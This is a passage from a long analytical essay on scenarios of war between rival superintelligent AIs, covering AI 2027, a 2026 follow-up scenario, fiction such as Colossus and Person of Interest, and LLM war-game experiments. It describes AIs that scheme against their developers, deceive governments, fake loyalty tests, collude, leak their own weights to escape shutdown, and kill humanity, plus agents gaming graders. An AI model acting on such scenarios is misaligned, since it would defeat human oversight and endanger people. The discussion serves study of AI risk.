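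Slow growth wouldn't prevent the scenario. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would still grow a thousandfold in twenty. Slow growth also helps a follower keep up, so Thorstad's argument weakens the prediction that one state will race ahead more than it weakens the prediction of an eventual war between equals.

### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, raised a different objection in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler thinks that people confuse the ability to do any task superbly with being a single agent with its own goals. Superhuman capability could instead come from many AI services, each of which would do a defined task with limited time and computing power, deliver a result and stop.

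One AI service might design a chip, a second test it and a third look for mistakes in the test. Services could also develop better services, so AI could speed up its own development without any system having the goal of improving itself. A government at war could ask several independently built planners for a strategy and have other systems criticise the results. Officials would then choose among the plans, and none of the systems would have a preference about who won the war.

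Critics reply that agents are more useful. A commander who has to break a campaign into thousands of small tasks will be slower than one who can tell a single system to win it. As these critics expected, AI companies now offer agents that work towards a goal for days. According to R&D World, the agents in the research test had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and open access to the web.

Still, an agent that can work for six days doesn't necessarily have goals that last beyond the task. The agents in that test did not pursue their goals relentlessly. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half their budget unspent. Drexler's distinction between capability and lasting goals therefore remains useful, even though companies have not kept to narrow services.

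The distinction is a stronger argument against wars that an AI would start for itself than against wars that a state would fight with AI. A collection of obedient services could fight the drone war that Critch and Tsimerman imagine, because the drones don't need goals of their own.

### Why war is hard to automate

Military institutions may limit AI more than Drexler's argument suggests. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay points out that commercial AI has succeeded where data are plentiful, situations recur and courts enforce the rules. These conditions are mostly absent in war, because major wars are rare, battlefield information is unreliable, and the enemy tries to make past data useless.

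Lindsay revives a warning that the computer scientist David Parnas gave in the 1980s. Parnas sat on a panel that advised on software for the automated shield the Reagan administration wanted against ballistic missiles. He resigned, arguing that nobody could write such software and trust it to work the first time. The programmers would have to guess what enemy missiles and decoys looked like, the enemy could change them on the day, and no test could reproduce a real attack.

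Military software normally becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. Programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships, and technicians left debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

Advanced AI weakens part of this argument, because an AI that can write software might fix a fault in seconds and could practise against copies of itself. But what it learned in a simulation might not apply to a real war, and the opposing AI would be changing its own methods just as quickly. Both sides would still face Parnas's central difficulty, that nobody can test a system under the conditions of a war that has never happened. This difficulty resembles Fearon's doubt about disarming strikes.

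Lindsay adds that new machines usually increase the need for the human work around them. Cars replaced horses but needed roads, petrol stations and mechanics. An army that automates its fighting will therefore need people to manage data, maintain systems and decide what the machines are for. Its opponents will reorganise too. Machine guns would easily defeat ancient Greek infantry, but a society that can make them rarely meets an enemy that still fights with spears.

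Lindsay's argument is weakest for computer networks, where data are plentiful and an attacker can often practise on copies of the target's software. This exception is important because quick victories in the scenario tend to depend on cyberattacks. Yet Lindsay associates cyber conflict with espionage and subversion, which tend to drag on without a clear result. Rival AIs might spend years stealing from each other and sabotaging each other's systems before anything like a decisive battle.

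### Does the scenario distract from present dangers?

Biddle accuses the technology industry of inventing doomsdays while neglecting a real one. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a language model. The model had no intentions and wasn't superintelligent. Biddle complains that politicians and journalists ask whether rogue AI will end humanity but seldom put the question to the Department of Defense.

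O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that AI companies benefit from a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only the people building it can keep everyone safe. The story also helps justify an arms race, since a government that believes it has no time to lose will be reluctant to slow its own companies down.

However, motives don't determine whether a danger is real. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that AI executives may have selfish reasons for their warnings but think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Some safeguards, such as a rule that officers must check an AI's evidence before they move forces, would have helped in the case of the ship and would also help with far more capable systems.

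The charge is fairest against versions of the scenario that begin with machines already fighting each other. These versions leave out the analysts, commanders and procurement officials who decide what military AI may do, and whose decisions outsiders can still influence. But the ship incident counts against the hope that institutions will adopt AI slowly where the stakes are high. A military command relied on a machine's output before anyone had checked it properly, though no rival had forced it to.

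### The assumptions still in dispute

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now most clearly resist the third of the scenario's five assumptions, that superintelligent systems will hold military power. They have softened their position on the first. Narayanan and Kapoor once called the concept of superintelligence incoherent but now want to measure how close AI is to automating its own development. Thorstad still rejects the fast route to superintelligence, though his argument does not rule out a slow one.

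The "normal technology" view gives little reason to doubt that two states could have comparable systems. Kapoor and his colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which makes a lasting monopoly less likely. Drexler's argument casts doubt on the fourth assumption for an AI with its own goals, but not for one whose goals are set by a government. These writers don't need to settle whether rival superintelligences would bargain, because they don't expect such systems to make the decisions.

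Their case therefore depends heavily on what governments do. A defence ministry can keep its AI away from weapons and command networks, and Lindsay gives good military reasons for caution. But the ministry can also give an AI more authority long before the rest of the economy has adapted, especially if officials believe a rival is about to do the same.

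## How forecasters have written the scenario out

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of superintelligence, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, from 2025 into the 2030s. The two governments hand their weapons to AI because each believes the other is doing so. In both of the forecast's endings, superintelligent AIs direct large military build-ups but do not go to war with each other.

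### How the authors wrote AI 2027

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present and asking what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. They scrapped the story and started again many times. To decide what was plausible, they extended existing trends and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a developing crisis. According to the online version, more than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts on AI policy and technology. Kokotajlo also had a record as a forecaster. In a shorter scenario from August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

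The early chapters of AI 2027, which cover 2025 and 2026, are based mostly on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores that the forecasters could extend in straight lines. In the story, AI greatly speeds up its own development from 2027, and the forecasters think this makes events much harder to predict. When they wrote it, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, though their median forecasts were later. By the time the AI systems start to bargain, the forecasters are guessing at the strategy of systems smarter than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. They call the whole task impossible, like forecasting a third world war but with even less history to go on. They wrote the scenario anyway because critics can't check a vague claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win.

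### An arms race that suits both machines

The endings divide in October 2027, when a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest model. Agent-4 does AI research better than any human, and some of the company's researchers suspect it is working against them. DeepCent, which has stolen an earlier model, is two months behind. The White House has asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, and hawks in Beijing want to move against Taiwan.

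In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses because the United States is winning. In 2028 the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two systems have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other against the humans.

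Each AI also persuades its own government to arm. Agent-5 tells American commanders that China is developing hypersonic missiles, interceptors and an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, and promises matching weapons within months. The commanders overcome their dislike of taking humans out of the decisions. DeepCent-2 makes the same case in Beijing. One American idea is to build a few thousand undersea drones to follow enemy nuclear submarines and attack them all at once. By 2029 the arsenals include insect-sized drones that poison soldiers and bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones.

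The generals believe they are in an arms race with China, and both sides are genuinely afraid. But the build-up also gives the AIs factories, robots and military authority that no government would have granted so quickly in calmer times. This ending therefore drops the assumption that each system fights for its own state.

The two governments then agree, at the AIs' suggestion, to stop arming and replace both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is officially meant to make both countries flourish, but it serves the AIs that designed it. In mid-2030, when people get in the way of its factories, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. In this ending, humanity dies out without the two superintelligences ever fighting.

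### A bargain with the weaker side

In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a less capable model whose reasoning people can read. The company loses its lead as a result, but the government makes OpenBrain's American competitors sell it most of their computing power, giving it five times as much as DeepCent. China fears that it will soon fall hopelessly behind and considers going to war.

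The two sides are already hacking and sabotaging each other. American attacks, and the precautions DeepCent has to take against them, slow DeepCent's work by about 25% in December 2027 and 40% by February 2028. This is the closest AI 2027 comes to a war between AI systems, and it continues for months without becoming a wider war.

Diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Inspectors could check that AI chips were switched off, or tamper-resistant devices could report what each chip was doing. Engineers on both sides think such methods might work, but the governments reach no agreement because neither wants to look as if it is giving in and neither is convinced that the other couldn't cheat.

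In February 2028 OpenBrain's AI gives the President three choices: hold back and lose to China, race to crush China at the risk of nuclear war, or make a deal. The President chooses to race, reasoning that even if China went to war, there would probably be time for a deal before anyone used nuclear weapons. At a summit in June, the Americans warn that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to serve China and supply tests to prove it. DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it runs security at the data centres where China carries out the tests.

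In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts OpenBrain's new superintelligence, Safer-4, and admits that it doesn't care about China at all. Safer-4 is aligned with its American overseers and is on the stronger side, so it gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 offers to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few per cent more. A public peace treaty hides this arrangement, and another Consensus-1 enforces both. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. In 2030 China's own AI systems help bring down the government in a bloodless coup.

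The Americans do much better than the Chinese leadership in this bargain, but the committee overseeing Safer-4 could use it to rule indefinitely. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee gives up that power. They also say this ending relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment, and that they don't recommend it as a plan.

### Three AIs divide the universe

Kokotajlo later conceded that the slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, which the AI Futures Project published in early 2026, Agent-4 resists, and OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it.

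Agent-4 expects its developers to discover its plans, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. DeepCent has its own AI, Deep-1, study the copy. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and the two systems join forces. They spread hundreds of thousands of copies of both systems through DeepCent's operations so that neither can easily betray the other. When the United States orders Agent-4 shut down, it publishes its own weights and offers itself to dozens of governments as protection against American domination.

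The United States responds by offering other countries a share of its computing power and access to Elara-3, an aligned American AI, if they let inspectors check their data centres for Agent-4. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India, Iran, Pakistan and Brazil, refuse and begin using Agent-4. Many governments later put it in charge of targeting for drones and cruise missiles, and it hacks into other governments' military software. It never gets into any country's nuclear command system.

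On 4 December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm hits a data centre that Elara-3's developer owns in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. Agent-4 and Deep-2, DeepCent's improved system, want the crisis to grow because a world war might weaken humanity enough for them to take over. But Elara-3 persuades the American government to seek a deal, and the United States limits its military response to destroying much of Iran's drone infrastructure.

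The two misaligned AIs then offer Elara-3 a settlement in which it can do as it likes with Earth and the three divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 manages the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

These terms are generous to the weaker side. Shortly before the drone strike, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a successful takeover at 10%. In Fearon's bargaining model, a rival should concede to them no more than their chance of winning plus its own losses from fighting. Elara-3 concedes 75% of space, so its losses from a war would have to equal at least 65% of everything at stake. Losses that large are conceivable, because the misaligned AIs have biological weapons and Elara-3 wants to avoid both mass death and the risk of losing everything. But this means that Elara-3 gets a worse deal because it cares about people. In the slowdown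 ending of AI 2027, by contrast, the aligned AI gets most of space from a rival that makes no comparable threat.

The AIs again design a Consensus-1 to enforce the agreement, but factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and accept intense surveillance, and the economy falls into disarray. From the spring, data centres gradually come back online, as auditors get devices that show whether a server is training AI and factories deliver the first of the new chips. The White House knows about the division of space, but other governments know only about an arms-control treaty. Some of them later fall when Elara-3 pursues American goals.

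### Why the machines keep settling

In all three endings, states arm, the AIs make peace without consulting them, and at least some people are harmed by terms they never saw. This repetition is weak evidence that superintelligences really would settle, because the same small group shaped all three stories. The 2026 scenario's author admits taking Consensus-1 from AI 2027. Two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected the interests of many nations, ran into problems. The author can't tell whether the resemblance comes from a lack of imagination or from "some genuinely interesting feature of reality".

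The AIs in these stories also have unusually good conditions for a bargain. They can talk in private, the prize is vast and easy to divide, and in the two endings with an aligned AI, the misaligned ones have little interest in Earth. They can also build a successor that will keep their agreement. This is plausible within the story of the race ending, because Agent-4 has already learned to understand and rewrite its own mind. In the 2026 scenario, the AIs have to bargain earlier, and even after Consensus-1 is running they aren't entirely sure it will honour their secret deal. The peaceful ending would have been much harder to write if governments had cut communication between the systems, or if two of the systems had wanted the same planet.

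In comments on the 2026 scenario, Kokotajlo says that so much upheaval followed by a grand treaty feels a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. He still takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. The exercises lend the scenario some support, although people playing AIs may be readier to compromise than the AIs would be. Kokotajlo also suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, "or perhaps there really would have been WW3".

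The scenario's author agrees that the deal could collapse, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would try to take over and a world war would follow. The author chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. In its summary of AI 2027, the AI Futures Project likewise concludes that a race to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". The group therefore considers war possible, though none of these endings depicts it.

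In 2026 Kokotajlo's team published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the team thinks should happen. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of cautious alignment work. People negotiate the agreement themselves, before they depend on AI to explain its terms. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that companies in several countries would develop AI slowly under the plan, over perhaps ten years instead of one.

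### Versions without a bargain

In Zweibelson's story, the American and Chinese AIs destroy each other in May 2030 without ever negotiating. The war follows an "AI Cold War" between the "Free World" and its authoritarian rivals, during which the American AI develops defences that can stop any incoming weapon. Those defences would threaten China's nuclear deterrent even without an attack.

The American AI then takes over its country's defences all at once. This is nearly the opposite of AI 2027's slowdown ending, where both countries replace their chips gradually and in step so that neither can gain by breaking the treaty. Zweibelson's Chinese AI faces a sudden shift in power and has a strong reason to strike before it becomes permanent. That makes the war easier to understand, but Zweibelson doesn't explain why two systems that can do a century of science in a few years never try to talk.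 The two AIs can't directly harm people, so humanity survives, though neither country is sure who won.

Other forecasters have described futures in which there is no superintelligence to fight a war. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sets out five scenarios based on whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several control it. In the scenario "Plateau", developers run out of high-quality data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. Investors lose interest in ever-larger models. By early 2027 American and Chinese officials no longer expect AI to bring a decisive military advantage, and talk of an arms race largely fades, though their trade war continues. The scenario's timing has already proved wrong, because it has progress levelling off by late 2026, when AI was producing proofs of famous open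 problems in mathematics.

One of its two endings is a mild AI winter, with useful products and little alarm. The other involves violence but no superintelligence. A final, enormous training run succeeds, another company publishes the weights of a comparable model, and within months outsiders remove its safeguards. Criminals use it to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments, and the major powers often ignore the attacks when the victims are their rivals. After hackers compromise thousands of American servers, the emergency shutdown causes billions in damage. The United States, the European Union and China then hurriedly pass matching laws against publishing the most powerful models.

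## How films and novels depict rival superintelligences

Novelists and film-makers imagined rival military AIs long before forecasters did. *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, is the closest precedent for the endings of AI 2027. Joseph Sargent filmed it in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. In both versions, American and Soviet defence computers join forces against the governments that built them.

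### Rivals that become one machine

In the novel, the American government gives Colossus, a computer deep inside the Rocky Mountains, irreversible control of its nuclear weapons because it expects an unemotional machine to make the world safer. Colossus soon announces that the Soviet Union has a similar system, Guardian. The computers ask to be linked, and both governments agree. In the film, they begin with multiplication tables and quickly move on to mathematics no human can follow, in a code no human can interpret.

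The two leaders fear that the machines are trading secrets, so they cut the link. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country solely to make the governments reconnect them, and the leaders hurriedly restore the link. In the film, Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the American missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. The machines later merge, aim both arsenals at the countries they don't yet control, and answer a sabotage attempt with two nuclear explosions. Colossus has ended war, as its designers wanted, and it intends to rule the world.

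Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) also ends with a single machine. The Cold War becomes a world war between the United States, the Soviet Union and China. The war grows so large that each country builds an underground computer, called an Allied Mastercomputer or AM, to coordinate its weapons and troops. The American AM becomes conscious and absorbs the other two. It hates its makers for the limits they built into it, so it kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive and tortures for more than a century.

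Ellison and Jones both give fairly good reasons why a government would hand its weapons to a machine. In Ellison's story, the war is too big for people to coordinate, and human operators give up control of the drone fleets for the same reason in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario. In Jones's novel, the President is glad to be rid of the responsibility.

### Machines that lose interest in war

In *WarGames*, a 1983 film directed by John Badham, the military automates for another reason. Many American missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys in a surprise drill, so engineers replace them with WOPR, a supercomputer that constantly simulates wars. A teenage hacker who thinks he has found a games company starts a round of "Global Thermonuclear War", playing as the Soviet Union. WOPR can't tell the game from reality, so it sends American commanders false reports of a Soviet attack and then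 tries to work out the launch codes itself. The boy and WOPR's inventor make it play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. WOPR then tries every nuclear strategy it knows, finds that none wins, and gives up.

TomDispatch's *AI Versus AI* calls *WarGames* prophetic and uses it to introduce the danger of superintelligent machines fighting one another. But the film has only one machine, which plays both sides. The danger comes from officers who believe false data, so the film is closer to Biddle's account of the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship.

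In the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, published in part in 1973 and in full in 1981, the Pentagon builds a computer called Golem to help fight wars. As Golem becomes far more intelligent than people, it finds military thinking logically inconsistent and loses interest in it. It lectures on human evolution and on itself, and describes an earlier military computer, Honest Annie, that is far more intelligent than Golem. Golem then stops communicating, for reasons nobody discovers.

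Lem's story assumes that intelligence changes what a machine wants. If that were true, neither side in the scenario would have a machine willing to fight. But an AI might see every flaw in its government's strategy and still try to carry it out.

### AI against AI

Most of the Terminator series is about a war between humanity and Skynet, an American defence system. *Terminator Zero*, an animated series that Netflix released in 2024, adds a second AI. Malcolm Lee, a scientist in Tokyo in 1997, builds Kokoro to oppose Skynet, but Kokoro studies human history and doubts that humanity deserves to survive. When Skynet launches nuclear strikes across the Western Hemisphere and much of Asia, Lee has little choice but to switch Kokoro on. Kokoro's robots overpower Japan's armed forces, and it offers the population protection from Skynet in exchange for submission. In the AI Futures Project's early-2026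 scenario, some governments similarly accept an escaped AI as protection against American domination.

Kokoro eventually decides to defend people, but the series ends before the two AIs fight a full war. Its developer, Mattson Tomlin, had planned to show the war in two more seasons. In February 2026 he confirmed that there would be no more seasons because too few people had watched the first.

The fullest contest between AIs is in *Person of Interest*, which ran for 103 episodes on the American network CBS from 2011 to 2016. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the programmer Harold Finch builds "the Machine" to predict terrorism for the US government. It turns out to be conscious and begins to help Finch's small team. Its rival, Samaritan, belongs to a private intelligence firm, accepts directions from people outside the system, and removes anyone it considers a threat to order.

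The two AIs meet once, through human representatives, and argue about whether people are better off with free will or firm guidance. They part knowing that Samaritan will try to destroy the Machine. Most of the fighting is secret and relies on surveillance, false identities and human agents. Finch finally releases a computer virus that will destroy both AIs along with much of the world's computing infrastructure. Samaritan sends a copy of itself to a Russian satellite, but a copy of the Machine follows and destroys it there.

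This long campaign of spying and subversion resembles what Lindsay expects of cyber conflict. The failed meeting is also believable, because the Machine and Samaritan both care about how the same people should live, and neither trusts the other to decide. Compromise is much harder for them than for the rival systems in AI 2027, which can divide the resources of space.

### A war fought by calculation

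In "A Taste of Armageddon", a *Star Trek* episode from 1967, two planets have been at war for 500 years without damaging each other's cities. Computers simulate the attacks, and a treaty requires the people counted as dead to report to disintegration chambers. When the simulation counts the starship *Enterprise* as destroyed, officials expect its crew to report too. Captain Kirk destroys the computers, so both planets face the prospect of a real war and have a reason to make peace.

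Rival AIs might accept the result of a simulated war to settle a dispute without fighting, but these planets use simulation to keep a war going. Fearon's bargaining model helps explain why, since smaller losses from fighting narrow the bargaining range. If simulation cut the combined losses in the earlier example from 25 points to 5, a much smaller disagreement about who was winning could eliminate the range. Kirk widens it by making war more destructive again.

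The episode therefore raises a reasonable objection to schemes for making conflict between AIs less destructive, because a less destructive war may last longer. Safe Pareto improvements are meant to avoid this by leaving each side's incentives unchanged.

### The stories beside the forecasts

The table compares these stories with two that forecasters and strategists have written.

| Story | Who fights whom | Whose goals the machines serve | Means and pace | What people do | How it ends |
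|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | Two AIs against their governments | Their own version of orders to prevent war | Nuclear threats, soon after they link up | Try sabotage and fail | One merged AI rules |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | Three states, then one AI against humanity | The states', then its own | World war, then more than a century of torture | Suffer | One AI and one human survivor |
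| *Golem XIV* | Nobody | Its own curiosity | No fighting | Listen to lectures | The AI falls silent |
| *WarGames* | One AI against an imaginary enemy | A game it was built to win | False data, then a race to stop a launch | Teach it that nobody can win | The AI gives up |
| *Terminator Zero* | Skynet against humanity, with Kokoro opposing it | Their own | Sudden nuclear strikes, then robots | Plead with Kokoro | Kokoro sides with people, war unfinished |
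| *Person of Interest* | Two AIs and their human agents | Rival ideas of what is good for people | Spying, killings and a virus, over several seasons | Do much of the fighting | A copy of the Machine survives |
| "A Taste of Armageddon" | Two planets | Their governments' | Simulated attacks over 500 years | Report to be killed | Peace talks |
| AI 2027, race ending | Two AIs against humanity | Their own | Persuasion over about two years, then biological weapons | Build the arsenals | A jointly designed successor rules |
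| Zweibelson's story | An American AI against a Chinese one | Mostly their states' | Retaliation within 12 hours | Hand over the defences | Both AIs destroyed |

Two of the best-known stories about rival states, *Colossus* and Ellison's, end with the machines merging into one, as several forecasts do. "A Taste of Armageddon" ends with two governments negotiating. The rival AIs in *Person of Interest* and *Terminator Zero* never merge, though neither contest is between states.

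Ellison's story also describes a conquest, since the American computer absorbs the others. *Colossus* is the only one in which machines of comparable strength join forces by choice, and they don't bargain as the systems in AI 2027 do. Both computers had orders to defend their countries, and they can apparently fuse without having to divide anything between them. The AIs in AI 2027 have different goals, so they need a new system to enforce their agreement. The apparent pattern therefore rests mostly on one plot, and the group of works is small and was chosen for its resemblance to the scenario.

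The plot of Jones's novel contains an argument worth taking seriously, which is that two defence computers might have more in common with each other than with their owners, and could discover this by communicating privately. Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligences by reasoning about how they could read each other's code. The novel is fiction, so it can't help to show whether he is right.

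Forecasters pay much more attention to logistics than novelists and filmmakers do. The AIs in AI 2027 must spend years building factories before they can do without people, whereas Colossus has everything it needs on its first day because the government has given it control of the missiles. Machines in films and novels also tend to threaten people openly, while those in AI 2027 rely on persuasion until they are ready to kill.

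### What drama changes

Films usually need an antagonist that the audience can recognise, so they give each side one machine with one personality. Colossus acquires a voice synthesiser, and the Machine in *Person of Interest* eventually speaks in the voice of a dead hacker who was devoted to it. A real AI system would probably run as many copies at once, as the systems in the early-2026 scenario do, and a scene in which a character argues with all of them would be hard to write.

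*Person of Interest* deals with copying, but limits it enough that one person can defeat the AI. The AI, Samaritan, stores its immune backup in a single Federal Reserve vault and has to escape through one particular antenna, so John Reese, a former CIA officer, can stop it from one rooftop. An AI that had prepared for years would presumably have had more than one backup.

Fictional machines also explain themselves. AM makes a long speech about hatred, Colossus broadcasts its terms to the world, and the two AIs in *Person of Interest* debate political philosophy. This helps an audience follow the conflict, but it removes one of the main difficulties in the researchers' versions, where officials can't tell what their own AI's goals are, let alone those of the enemy's AI. The exception is Lem's Golem, which delays its own development so that it can still talk to people and eventually goes silent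 for reasons nobody can explain.

Human heroes distort the endings most. In *WarGames*, a teenager and a grieving scientist teach a military computer in a few minutes that nuclear war is futile. Jonathan Nolan, who created *Person of Interest*, said that the finale would have lost its meaning if everyone had a happy ending, and that defeating Samaritan was always likely to require a sacrifice. That is a good dramatic reason for Reese to die, but it doesn't make it more likely that one brave person could defeat a superintelligence. *Colossus* is less comforting because the scientists' plans all fail.

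Writers also leave out ideas that audiences might not believe. An early script for *WarGames* included a defensive space laser run by an intelligent program, but the writers dropped the idea as too speculative. The Reagan administration was soon pursuing an automated missile shield, the project from which Parnas resigned.

### How much fiction shapes opinion

People who have never read a paper on AI and war may still have firm ideas about the subject from films. The political scientists J Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave call these ideas "synthetic experiences". In a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018), they argue that audiences combine the facts and fiction in a story into a mental picture that affects how they understand politics, rather than keeping the facts and discarding the fiction.

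Two other political scientists, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, tested one version of this idea in a survey experiment they describe for Good Authority. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten the public. Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked half the sample first about the popular science-fiction films and series they had seen and then about autonomous weapons, and reversed the order for the other half. They also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's answers.

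Neither the phrase nor the earlier film questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. When asked to explain their views, most people gave moral or tactical reasons, and only a few mentioned science fiction.

The experiment is good evidence against a large effect from a label or a brief reminder of films. It could have missed a small effect, because chance could produce a gap of up to about six percentage points with about 500 people in each half. It also couldn't measure the effect of growing up with *The Terminator*, because researchers can't remove that experience from half of a sample. The difference between fans and other people is harder to interpret, since people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about machines that kill.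 The result from changing the order of the questions is somewhat better evidence that films matter to fans, because Young and Carpenter controlled the order.

An earlier survey supports their main result. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that 55% of 1,000 Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 53% supported the campaign for a ban. Carpenter found that support for the campaign was about the same whether or not the question used the words "killer robots".

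Fiction may influence what people can imagine more than what they expect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021 and 2022 and half in 2024 and 2025. None were studying science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen.

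The students described vivid bad futures, often drawn from films. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and about a third used a film title or similar reference as shorthand, such as "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures had better hospitals and schools but few details. Most students didn't think the films would come true, though they often expected milder versions of the same problems. The students were a small group of young, educated people, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere.

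Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who can't picture a good future with AI will find it harder to work towards one. One of the students described a civil war of "humans against robots", which is the usual plot. People who have mostly seen that story may also find it hard to recognise a danger in which two governments trust their AIs completely, or in which the AIs settle a dispute at people's expense.

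Experiments with whole stories have found clearer effects than Young and Carpenter found with a label. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to support radical and violent political action. In an experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and colleagues, people who watched a full-length film about a humanoid robot came away with a clearer understanding of such robots than people who watched a different film. That understanding came from a script, so it may not have been more accurate. None of these studies tested opinions about war between AIs, and none followed the officials who would make decisions in one.

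### Why a film is not evidence

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people immediately mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. His essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* warns against starting from such examples, even when people know the stories are untrue. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that somebody invented and selected for a story. Unlike the wars a historian studies, the events in films about AI never happened, and writers chose them because they thought they would make a good film.

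A novelist or screenwriter also has to choose one outcome and show it in detail, whereas a forecaster can give a peaceful settlement a 60% chance and war 10%. The detail makes the chosen outcome feel more likely, even though each addition makes the story as a whole less likely to come true.

The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss a forecast because it sounds like a film. An observation supports a prediction only if it is more likely when the prediction is true than when it is false. Jones would have written *Colossus* in 1966 whether or not American and Chinese AIs were going to join forces in the 2030s. Someone who gave that alliance a 5% chance before reading the novel should still give it 5% afterwards. Rendall and colleagues expect officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but its resemblance to fiction is not evidence for or against its arrival.

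Nearly any forecast would resemble one of the seven works in the table, because their outcomes include world government by machine, extermination, indifference, a draw, and victory for the friendlier AI. Lem dated the foreword of *Golem XIV* 2027, which is by coincidence the year in the title of the best-known forecast.

A forecast's resemblance to fiction can still be a reason to ask where the idea came from. If the forecaster unknowingly borrowed an ending from a film, the forecast and the film aren't independent judgements, so the forecast deserves less weight, though the event itself is no less likely. The early-2026 scenario raises a similar worry about its own resemblance to AI 2027. The only way to resolve that worry is to examine each step of the argument for a settlement without relying on either story.

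## What experiments and incidents show about AI systems in conflict

Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, but researchers have put today's language models in charge of imaginary countries, made them play games against each other and let them attack simulated computer networks. This evidence bears mainly on two of the scenario's assumptions: that rival systems would fight rather than reach a settlement, and that they would have the military power to do so.

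### Simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight imaginary countries, some of which wanted to change the international order and others to preserve it. One language model played all eight countries in each run. On each of 14 simulated days, every country could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ten times in each of three situations: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

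All five models escalated early, and none de-escalated significantly by the end. They built up their armed forces in every situation, including the neutral one. Nuclear attacks were rare. In the neutral situation they made up about 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. The exception was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear attacks, and its justification for one included "We have it! Let's use it."

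These models are long out of date, but the arms race is still interesting because the same model played every country. Different national goals and histories were enough to set identical systems against each other. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models learned to escalate from academic writing on international relations, which covers how crises get worse more than how they end.

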